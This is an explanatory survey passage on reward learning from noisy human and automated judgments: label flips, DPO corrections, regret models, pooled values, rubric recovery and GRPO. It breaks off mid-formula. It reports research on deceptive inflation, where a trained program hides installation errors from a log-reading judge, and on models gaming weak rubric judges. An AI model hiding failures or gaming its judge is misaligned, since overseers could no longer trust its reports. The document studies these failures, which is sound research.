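Neither gap in the learner's knowledge changes which story is best, but both can matter in other tasks. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If a judge compares only short clips of equal length, a reward of +1 per step fits the choices as well as −1, because every clip's total rises by the same amount. Knox and colleagues point out that a robot trained on the +1 version would avoid the goal to keep collecting points. Comparisons between complete attempts of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete attempts with Bradley–Terry noise determine each attempt's total reward up to one shared constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

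The scale of the reward matters in RLHF because developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy scales the original probability of each answer in proportion to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. A reward gap of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. If the scale is wrong, training changes the chatbot too much or too little.

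Comparisons collected in one environment also give no information about the reward for events that can't happen there. If a robot learns in a house without stairs, every reward for falling downstairs fits the data equally well.

### Random flips

Judges can also click the wrong button, or misread which answer is which. Suppose a share ε of choices flip at random, however large the gap. The observed preference rate is then

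ε + (1 − 2ε) × P,

as with random errors in pass/fail labels. The table shows what happens if 20% of choices flip and a learner ignores this, with β = 1.

| True gap | Rate without flips | Rate with 20% flips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 |

If fewer than half the choices flip, the learner can still recover the order of the rewards, but the gaps between them shrink, the largest most of all. Since the observed rate of choosing the better option can't exceed 80%, the learner never infers a gap above ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. In the RLHF example, a gap of 1 would make the better answer only 1.8 times as likely, instead of 2.7 times.

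Even the ranking of the answers can change if the flip rate depends on the pair, a possibility that *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) includes in its model. Suppose a judge who prefers the second answer still picks the first one 40% of the time, but never makes the opposite mistake. If the better answer always comes second and its true preference rate is 62%, it wins only 37% of comparisons. Showing the answers in random order fixes this. If P is the better answer's true preference rate, it then wins at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6 × P, exactly as if 20% of choices flipped at random.

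### Can the learner find the flip rate?

Comparisons of a single pair of answers aren't enough to recover the difference in reward between them. A preference rate of 63.9% could come from a reward gap of 1 with 20% of the labels flipped, or from a gap of 0.57 with none flipped.

Comparisons among three answers can be enough to recover both the reward gaps and the flip rate, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1. If 20% of comparisons are flipped, the observed rates are 63.9% for A over B, 63.9% for B over C and 72.8% for A over C. A learner who assumes no flips infers a gap of 0.57 for each of the first two pairs, and so expects a gap of 1.14 between A and C and a rate of 75.7%, which is higher than the observed 72.8%. Within the Bradley–Terry model with flips, only a flip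 rate of 20% fits all three rates.

The learner must still assume that fewer than half the choices flip, because reversed rewards with a flip rate of 80% would give the same figures. The calculation becomes unreliable when all the gaps are small, because flips then shrink them by almost the same proportion and the rates still nearly add up. Very easy comparisons are the most informative about the flip rate, since nearly all the mistakes on them are flips.

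A judge who flips choices also differs from an inconsistent one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models of both kinds, in which each judge has their own flip rate or consistency β. At a gap of 1, an inconsistent judge with β = 0.57 picks the better answer 63.9% of the time, the same as our judge with 20% flips. At a gap of 5, the inconsistent judge picks it 94.5% of the time and the judge who flips only 79.6%. If several judges share the same underlying scores, a negative β can identify a judge who systematically prefers the worse answer.

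A low estimated flip rate can show that disagreements are not accidental. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare diagrams of the allowed electron energies in different crystals, and ranked the crystals by a formula meant to capture what the experts were looking for. About 21% of the experts' votes disagreed with the formula, but the estimated flip rate was only about 5%.

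The experts also tended to depart from the formula on the same pairs. If two experts each departed from it independently on 20% of pairs, they would disagree with each other on 32%. When ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts disagreed less often than they would have if their departures were independent. Shared difficulty in judging certain pairs could explain some of this, but Okabe and colleagues found that the excess agreement remained after they allowed for it. The experts seemed to share a criterion that the formula lacked, so treating their departures as flips would have removed useful information.

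### Correcting for flips

If the flip rate is known, the learner can undo its effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. For each comparison, let L be the training loss if the recorded choice is right and L′ the loss if the opposite choice is right. Their method, rDPO, replaces L with

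((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss on the unflipped choice. In our example, it corrects the observed rate of 63.9% to (0.639 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 73.1%, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does for pass rates.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds ε × L′ instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but shrinks the gap again, from 0.57 to 0.34 in the example.

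Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of rDPO is at most on the order of

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of features, and data that cover those features well. By this bound, 20% flips require 2.8 times as many comparisons as none, and 40% flips require 25 times as many. The learner also has to know ε. Assuming 30% flips when the true rate is 20% would turn a gap of 1 into 1.71.

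Another approach is to look for individual comparisons whose labels were flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A comparison with weight 1/2 has no influence, and one with weight 0 counts as a preference for the other answer. The method, RW-DPO, starts from an ordinary DPO fit and lowers the weight of each comparison that the fit contradicts more than mildly. The rest keep a weight of 1. The method then refits the model and repeats the process.

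It is hard to tell whether a single choice between two options was flipped unless their rewards are far apart. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped choices are equally common and the learner already knows the true rewards, even the best test is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards in units where β = 1. That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. To find every flip among n comparisons, the learner needs gaps of about ln n, or 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons.

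Luo and colleagues also compare what is known about several methods.

| Method | Treatment of suspect choices | Theoretical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Applies one correction to all | Small error if the flip rate is known |
| ROPO | Reduces their weight | The algorithm converges, though not necessarily to the truth |
| FA-DPO | Predicts flips from features of the comparison | Correct in the long run if the prediction model is right |
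| R3M | Adjusts individual comparisons | Requires the share of flips to shrink toward zero |
| RW-DPO | Reduces their weight or reverses them | Finds the right direction with a fixed share of flips |

The guarantee for RW-DPO applies to a simplified model and requires a starting fit that points in roughly the right direction. It also assumes that reward gaps grow as the dataset does, so unflipped choices are almost always right. Real judges are often unsure, and the method could then reverse an honest choice in a close comparison. In a practical test, Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels used to train a language model. RW-DPO performed no worse as the flip rate rose, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

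### Judges who compare decisions

All these corrections assume that judges compare rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people often compare the quality of decisions instead. In one of their examples, a clip ends while a car is speeding toward a brick wall. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

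Knox and colleagues model this with regret, which here means how much reward a clip's decisions gave up compared with the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward still obtainable from a position. Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so V(start) is −10. Two steps toward the goal cost 2 and leave V(end) at −8, for a regret of 0. Two steps away also cost 2 but leave V(end) at −12, for a regret of 4. A judge who compares rewards has no preference between the clips, while one who compares regret, with β = 1, prefers the steps toward the goal 98.2% of the time.

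Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify all the optimal policies, even if the judge makes no errors. This is because a clip has zero regret exactly when every decision in it is optimal. The regret model also solves the problem of the robot that avoids its goal, since adding 2 to the reward of every step would change which clips have the least regret. In the earlier story example, an error-free judge of regret prefers the experimental story when w is 1.1, even if the experiment fails, and the safe story when w is 0.9.

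The proof assumes that the learner uses the regret model and that the judge can recognise good decisions. The second assumption is doubtful when the judge isn't an expert. Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on people who compared clips from a simple delivery game. It predicted their choices better than the reward model did, and the policies learned with it tended to perform better.

A learner doesn't always need to know which model applies. If two attempts start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward, so both models predict the same choices.

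### Judges who see only part of what happened

A consistent judge can also prefer the worse attempt because something important was hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the judge forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected rewards under that belief. A learner that ignores this infers how good each attempt looks to the judge instead of its true reward.

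In the main example, a program installs software while the judge sees only a log. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −5, and no attempt 0. Installation works half the time. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the program hid an error and a 90% chance that it made no attempt, so the judge values an empty log at −0.5.

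| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Make no attempt | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF with unlimited comparisons would teach the program to hide errors. With these numbers, showing errors looks better only if the judge attributes more than 80% of empty logs to hidden errors.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better by making the judge overestimate it more. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real reward to stop the judge from underestimating it. For example, a program may fill the log with details the judge doesn't want, because the judge would otherwise assume the program had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the judge sees depends only on what happened, any policy that looks best to the judge but isn't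 has at least one of these problems.

A learner who knows the judge's beliefs can do better, but some of the reward may remain unidentifiable. In the example, the comparisons reveal that an empty log looks worth −0.5, which is the average

0.1 × hidden failure + 0.9 × no attempt.

The true values of −5 and 0 fit, but so do 4 and −1. Under the second pair, hiding errors would be the best policy. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, the remaining ambiguity consists of all changes to the reward that change the judge's expected values only by a constant. Sometimes the only such changes add a constant to every total reward. The total rewards are then identifiable up to that constant, and a small mistake about the judge's beliefs causes only a small error in them.

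In simulations of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed, accounting for the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the reward was still ambiguous. A more reliable remedy is to show the judge everything in some comparisons, which in the software example would directly reveal the value of a hidden failure.

### Judges with different values

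Developers usually combine comparisons from many people and fit one reward to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The chatbot can either mention the Pell Grant, which supports students from low-income families, or leave it out. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

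These comparisons look the same as they would if nobody wanted the information and 20% of choices were flipped. A learner that corrected for a 20% flip rate would conclude that everyone preferred not to have the information.

With more than two options, the fitted reward ranks them by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which an option wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons in which every pair appears equally often. Suppose three judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two judges rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most judges prefer A to B and A would come first if C were left out.

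Judges can exploit this. If the three who prefer A falsely report the order A, C, B, the average for B falls to 40% and A wins with 60%.

The fitted reward ranks options by their average value if the differences between judges act like ordinary noise that is identically distributed and independent across options. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the information matters far more to some users than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled, anonymous comparisons, because the comparisons record which option each person prefers but not by how much.

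A learner can detect that its data omit something that influenced the judges' choices. *Distributional preference learning* estimates a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

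This also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so for 13.4%. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

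A learner can also try to recover several rankings from anonymous comparisons. In simulations, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recovered the original scores in most settings. The method failed when there were many similar rankings or when noise dominated the comparisons.

### Separating consensus from disagreement

If the learner knows which judge made each comparison, it can estimate separate scores for each. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, split each judge's scores into two parts:

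judge's score = sensitivity × consensus score + judge-specific disagreement.

In their example, A is correct but terse code, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. One judge is a coding expert and the other two are generalists.

| Answer | Expert | Each generalist | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| C | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

A beats B in only 30.6% of the pooled comparisons, so a pooled model ranks B first. More comparisons would only increase its confidence in that ranking. The new method also identifies B as the consensus choice, but shows that the expert prefers A.

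The method defines consensus as the average of the judges' scores and requires the disagreement to be unrelated to it. The split between the two is unique, apart from arbitrary signs in the description of the disagreement, if each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and each judge's comparisons connect all the answers. The average scores must also not all be zero, and the separate patterns of disagreement must differ in strength.

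These conditions are enough to identify what the panel thinks, which may differ from the truth. The average also gives more weight to consistent judges, because each judge's scores are multiplied by that judge's β. If two judges have the same values but one has twice the β, that judge's scores are twice as large.

In a simulation with six judges who were reliable on mathematics and three who were reliable on coding, the method recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs. A method that allowed only for differences in sensitivity recovered it in 35 runs, and pooling recovered it in none. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the method predicted 65% of unseen choices, compared with 58% for both alternatives. But when the researchers added a biased source with about as many comparisons as the whole original panel, the correlation between the method's rankings before and after the addition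 was only 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and −0.33 on another dataset.

### Choosing when several rewards fit

Sometimes the learner has to act before it can narrow the possibilities to one reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose listing every reward that fits the feedback and making the choice whose worst possible loss across those rewards is smallest. That loss also measures how inadequate the feedback is for the task.

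In one example, a learner estimates how much Alice prefers one driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback leave a range of possible answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner chooses the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could give an error as large as 1.64. The true answer was 0.39, but the range includes negative numbers, so the learner can't be sure which policy Alice prefers.

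Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves problems of this kind with a manageable amount of data and computation if some reward satisfies all the feedback by a margin. It treats each comparison as a strict rule about which option is better, so a single flipped choice can exclude the true reward, which invalidates the bound on the worst-case error.

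## Can a hidden rubric be recovered criterion by criterion?

A learner can recover a rubric one criterion at a time if the feedback concerns individual criteria, or if the criteria occur in enough different combinations to separate their effects. HELiX, the tolerant algorithm described earlier, keeps or discards each hypothesis as a whole. But a rubric can be split into criteria and weights, so a learner can use a single comment to determine one part while the others remain uncertain. If an editor might be using any selection from 20 criteria, there are more than a million possible rubrics, but a writer who can ask about each criterion separately needs to ask only 20 questions.

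### Solving for the weights

The easiest case is a writer who knows the criteria and sees both the total mark for each story and which criteria it met. If v₁, v₂ and so on are 1 for the criteria that a story meets and 0 for the others, then

total mark = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ,

and each story gives one equation for the weights. If a story with a good plot and good style gets 5 points and one with only a good plot gets 3, style is worth 2. To find m weights, the writer needs m stories whose equations are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. When the marks are noisy, the writer can collect more stories and use *least-squares regression*, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted marks.

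Regression can't separate two criteria that always occur together. If the stories with good plots are exactly the stories with good style, the marks determine only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 3 and 2 fit as well as 5 and 0. A single story with a good plot and bad style would separate them. When two criteria nearly always occur together, their weights can be estimated, but less precisely. A correlation of ρ between the two criteria multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

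*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used regression to recover the criterion weights for four university chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had graded 1,240 student answers and recorded which of 27 criteria each answer met, but the dataset didn't include the points for each criterion. Every estimated weight was close to 1 or 2, as expected if the original rubric used whole points. On three of the questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks (an R² of at least 0.985). On the fourth, on hybrid orbitals, R² was only 0.542.

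Rao and Callison-Burch give two reasons for the poor fit. The assistants gave 13 answers the full 9 points without ticking any criteria, and they adjusted the marks of 51 of the 298 answers by hand. The first reason is probably enough to explain the poor fit, since a rough calculation from the published distribution of marks suggests that those 13 answers alone would reduce R² to about 0.5. It is less clear why the manual adjustments would worsen the fit, because the regression subtracts them before it fits the weights.

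The weights may be correct despite the poor fit. The 13 answers with no ticked criteria have a predicted mark of 0 whatever the weights are, so they lower R² without affecting the estimates. The estimated weights for that question are all 1.00 or 2.00 and add up to 9, the full mark. Even when R² is 1, individual weights can be wrong, because if two criteria always occur together, only their combined weight can be estimated.

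Random errors in the total marks make the estimated weights less precise, but they average out over many answers. Random errors in the verdicts on the criteria shrink the estimated weights, and more answers don't fix this. Suppose half the stories meet a criterion worth 2 points, and a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 records which ones do. Of the stories the judge passes, 82% really meet the criterion, as do 11% of those it fails. If the criterion is unrelated to the others, the average marks of the two groups therefore differ by about 1.4 points (0.71 × 2) instead of 2.

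### Finding the criteria

Regression must start from a list of criteria. TRACE, the algorithm by Li and colleagues described earlier, builds this list from a larger set of candidates. It tests one candidate at a time, using answers that satisfy that candidate and every criterion already on the list. It keeps the candidate only if a fixed number of rounds pass without a contradiction.

In one published run, the user wanted sports programmes on television from the 1980s, and TRACE had 36 candidate requirements. It first tried "film". The feedback was that the recommendations were not all TV shows, not all about sport and not from the 1980s, so TRACE dropped "film" after one round. It then tested "TV show", "1980s" and "sport" in turn. Each survived 15 rounds, and TRACE had the complete list after 46 rounds.

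The reply to the first test contradicted "film" and named three requirements to test next. Li and colleagues call the first use *falsification* and the second *identification*. With falsification access, the learner can tell only whether a reply contradicts its current list, so it has to pick candidates at random. With identification access, it can also extract the name of a requirement that the answer violated, and TRACE tests these named requirements first.

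The difference affects how many tests TRACE needs. Let H be the number of candidates and K the number of true requirements. With falsification alone, each random pick has a probability of at least 1/H of being any particular missing requirement. The probability of missing it in N picks is therefore at most (1 − 1/H)^N, which is small once N is several times H. Li and colleagues prove that

H × ln(2K/δ)

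tests are enough to find all the requirements with probability 1 − δ, if each test is long enough to expose false candidates. A false candidate that draws a contradiction in 30% of rounds, for example, has only a 0.5% chance of surviving 15 rounds.

With identification, the number of tests depends on K/p_ext instead of H, where p_ext is the minimum probability that a contradictory reply identifies a missing requirement. Each test has at least this probability of either discovering a true requirement or adding one to the list, and there are only K requirements to discover and add.

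The advantage appears in the bounds only when there are many candidates. With 36 candidates, three requirements and a 5% risk, the falsification bound is 173 tests. The identification bound is higher, at 473 tests, even if every contradictory reply yields a name, because its proof uses larger constants. The identification bound becomes smaller than the falsification bound at about 100 candidates.

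In practice, names helped much sooner. Li and colleagues tested both versions on the code-breaking game Mastermind, where each requirement is the colour of one position. With 9 candidates, TRACE needed an average of 9.1 tests without names and 3.9 with them. With 60 candidates, it needed 50.8 tests without names and 18.1 with them, and names raised its success rate from 74% to 99%.

The identification proof also requires every false candidate to be incompatible with the true requirements. This is reasonable when the criterion is a film's decade, since a film from the 1970s can't be from the 1980s, but less reasonable for most rubrics. A writer might test "contains a ghost" with an editor who has no opinion about ghosts, and no reply would contradict it. The falsification proof allows TRACE to add harmless extra criteria like this one. TRACE can therefore reach answers that meet the whole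 hidden rubric without identifying the rubric exactly, and it doesn't estimate weights.

### Acceptable answers without the full rubric

On RecMovie, a film-recommendation task, TRACE's final recommendations satisfied the user in 90% of runs with names and 51% without them. The best prompting methods with the same kinds of feedback reached 42% and 35%. TRACE had an advantage in this comparison because it made more recommendations, about 60 per run in the version with names. When Li and colleagues allowed every method up to 60, TRACE reached 86% and the best alternative 48%.

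Testing each named requirement before adding it made a large difference. Methods that immediately added every named requirement succeeded in at most 23% of runs. Their lists contained all the true requirements in 94% of runs, but they also contained false ones that ruled out good films. TRACE's lists were complete in only 59% of runs. TRACE often succeeded anyway, because a recommendation can meet a requirement that isn't on the list.

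Li and colleagues also replaced some names with wrong ones, such as the wrong decade. The table gives the share of runs in which the final recommendations satisfied the user.

| Names replaced | TRACE | Best method without testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Wrong names waste some of TRACE's tests, but most of these names fail them. Catching them depends on the *detector*, which decides whether a reply contradicts the list. The experiment corrupted only the names and left the detector accurate. When Li and colleagues replaced the rule-based detector with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, success without names fell from 51% to 12%.

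### False alarms

The proofs allow the detector to miss a contradiction, because a false candidate will probably lead to another in a later round. But the detector must never report a contradiction while the list still allows a best answer, which is a much stronger condition than unbiasedness.

The experiments support the first half of this assumption. When Li and colleagues deleted half the replies at random, the share of runs in which TRACE found acceptable recommendations at some point fell only from 95% to 93%. False alarms are more harmful. If just 5% of replies seem to contradict a true requirement, a ten-round test rejects that requirement 40% of the time, and three true requirements all pass their first test only 21% of the time.

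A tolerance like the one in HELiX would help. The table compares three rules under the assumption that each round's reply independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a true criterion and a 50% chance of contradicting a false one.

| Rule | Rejects a true criterion | Accepts a false criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, no contradictions allowed | 40% | 0.1% |
| 10 rounds, up to 2 allowed | 1.2% | 5.5% |
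| 20 rounds, up to 4 allowed | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The learner would need a rough idea of both rates to choose the limit. Each round must also provide new evidence. In the run with the sports programmes, the replies stayed the same throughout each 15-round test, so a detector that misread a reply in one round could misread it in all 15.

### Combining noisy verdicts

A learner that knows the criteria still has to turn noisy verdicts on them into a reward, usually by adding up the points for the criteria an answer meets. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, instead treats each verdict as evidence about a single hidden quantity, just as an examiner might infer a student's ability from their answers to a set of questions. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to rubrics in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* and call the result Rubric Response Theory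 (RRT).

In their model, an answer of quality z meets criterion j with probability

Φ(aⱼ × (z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The *difficulty* bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The *discrimination* aⱼ, which must be positive, controls how steeply the chance rises with quality. For a criterion with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, an answer of quality 1 passes 84% of the time and an answer of quality −1 passes 16% of the time.

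RRT scores an answer by finding the quality that maximizes the product of a bell-shaped prior for quality and the probabilities of all the answer's verdicts. Suppose a rubric has two one-point criteria, with difficulties of 0 and 2 and discriminations of 1. An answer that meets only one criterion gets one point, whichever criterion it meets. With a standard normal prior, RRT gives the answer about 0.4 if it meets the easier criterion and about 0.6 if it meets the harder one, because meeting the harder criterion is stronger evidence of quality.

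A neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and training then updates the network with new verdicts. The procedure alternates between estimating the answers' quality and re-estimating the criteria's difficulty and discrimination, as the Dawid–Skene method does for judges. It also needs a similar independence assumption, that among answers of equal quality, meeting one criterion does not make an answer more or less likely to meet another.

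Real rubrics satisfy this only approximately. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording. Two criteria that measure nearly the same thing provide little more evidence than one, but RRT counts them as two pieces of evidence.

A more basic objection is that RRT ignores the rubric's points. Points express how much a criterion matters, while discrimination measures how well it predicts the others. If an answer's safety has little to do with its general quality, a safety criterion will have low discrimination and hardly affect the reward, even if the rubric's author gave it the most points. Yazdani and colleagues therefore restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all become easier to meet as one shared quality increases, which excludes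 a rubric that rewards both brevity and detail.

RRT's benefits were modest. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rest. They scored the predictions on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. RRT scored 79.5%, compared with 69.3% for the average of the other verdicts, but a version of RRT that gave every criterion the same discrimination scored 79.4%. All three methods scored 65.8% at ranking answers on a single criterion. RRT's advantage therefore came mostly from accounting for how hard each criterion was.

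In tests with 20% corruption, when errors affected only some criteria, RRT's rewards stayed closer to the error-free ones than a simple count of criteria did. The count did slightly better when random errors affected all criteria equally, and when the judge's leniency depended on an answer's length.

After Yazdani and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with RRT, its answers met about 75.1% of the criteria on average, compared with about 73.4% after training on the points, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each figure comes from one training run per dataset, so the evidence that RRT improves answers is weak.

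There is better evidence that RRT reduces the amount of judging needed. RRT can estimate how much each unjudged criterion would reveal about the current answers. A criterion that the answers will almost certainly meet, or almost certainly fail, reveals little. With only the most informative half of the criteria judged, RRT came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with all of them judged. Ordinary training with a random half judged lost 2.3 points.

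### Verdict error and specification error

A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misjudges a criterion (*verdict error*) or because the rubric has the wrong criteria or weights (*specification error*). For each criterion, let v be the correct verdict and u the judge's, and let w be the correct weight and s the weight in the rubric. A criterion missing from the rubric has s = 0, and one that doesn't belong there has w = 0. The error in the total score is then

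sum of s × (u − v) + sum of (s − w) × v.

The first sum is verdict error and the second is specification error. Suppose plot should be worth 3 points and style 2, but the rubric gives plot only 1. A story has both, and the judge overlooks its style, so the story gets 1 point instead of 5. Of the four missing points, two are verdict error, which a better judge could fix, and two are specification error, which would remain even with a perfect judge.

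Verdict error can be small when the rubric contains a clear answer key. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six language models grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2%. Six costlier judges gave nearly the same scores.

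Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured reliability by the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria but with the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. On these questions, the judges evidently relied on the official answer and barely used the criteria. But Lin had no human grades for comparison, so the agreement could include mistakes that all the judges shared.

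Verdicts on separate criteria can be much less reliable. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade some of the chemistry answers, it matched the teaching assistants on 80.7% of 819 verdicts. In a separate run, it matched them on 93.1% of answers for one criterion but had a J of 0, the same J a judge would get by passing every answer.

The judge did worst on the criterion "partially explains" the relationship between potential energy and ionization energy, matching the assistants on only 5 of 32 answers. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the difficulty of judging partial credit, but the criterion's wording may also be a cause. Another criterion covered full explanations, and an answer that fully explains the relationship also partially explains it. If the assistants ticked "partially" only for incomplete explanations, the judge may have applied the text correctly, in which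 case the disagreement comes from specification error rather than verdict error.

Experts can also choose poor weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with votes on which criteria were essential, cast by five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the less essential criteria tended to have higher weights. Some of these cases could be the model's mistakes rather than the experts', and with five votes per criterion, others could be due to chance.

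The same study shows why bad weights are easy to overlook. Aich and colleagues computed 17 measures of rubric quality, such as how relevant and how repetitive the criteria were. When they moved weight from essential criteria to others without changing the text, the only measure that changed was the one that used the weights.

### Training on rubric rewards

Even a fallible judge can provide a useful reward. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to follow complex instructions, using rubric scores from Gemini 3 Flash. Its average score on 81 prompts that weren't used in training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But they used the same prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When a second judge graded new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

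Gupta and Joshi review several experiments that separate the two types of error in training. In one, reversing the criteria, so that training rewarded the opposite behaviour, cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9. Leaving out some criteria, which still rewards the right behaviour on the rest, did much less damage. In another experiment, a model trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with one.

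A third experiment compared weak and strong judges. On medical rubrics, the weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 6.8% of met ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. As training with the weak judge continued, the share of newly credited criteria that the model didn't really meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge there was no such trend, but judges who compared answers without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges may be biased, but if they were right, the model had learned to meet the criteria at the expense of something the rubric left out.

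## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge?

If a judge's errors are random, training against it still improves a model as long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones, but progress is slower than with a perfect judge. If the errors follow a pattern, the model can learn to produce the answers that the judge wrongly passes, and its accuracy may stall or fall almost to zero.

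The usual setting is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which developers use to train language models on mathematics and programming. The model answers a question, an automatic judge gives the answer a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails, and training makes passing answers more likely. The judge may be a program that compares the answer with an answer key, a set of tests for code, or another language model.

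### Learning from a group of answers

Many developers use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
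4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If two answers out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

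### Why the sign of J matters

Rad and colleagues work out how random errors affect these updates. Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. By the earlier formula for the expected verdict, the overall pass rate is

q = (1 − FNR) − J × p,

where J is Youden's index. In a large group, the average reward is close to q and the standard deviation is close to σ = √(q × (1 − q)). Subtracting q from the pass rates of correct answers (1 − FNR) and wrong ones (FPR), then dividing by σ, gives the average advantages:

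correct answers: J × p / σ

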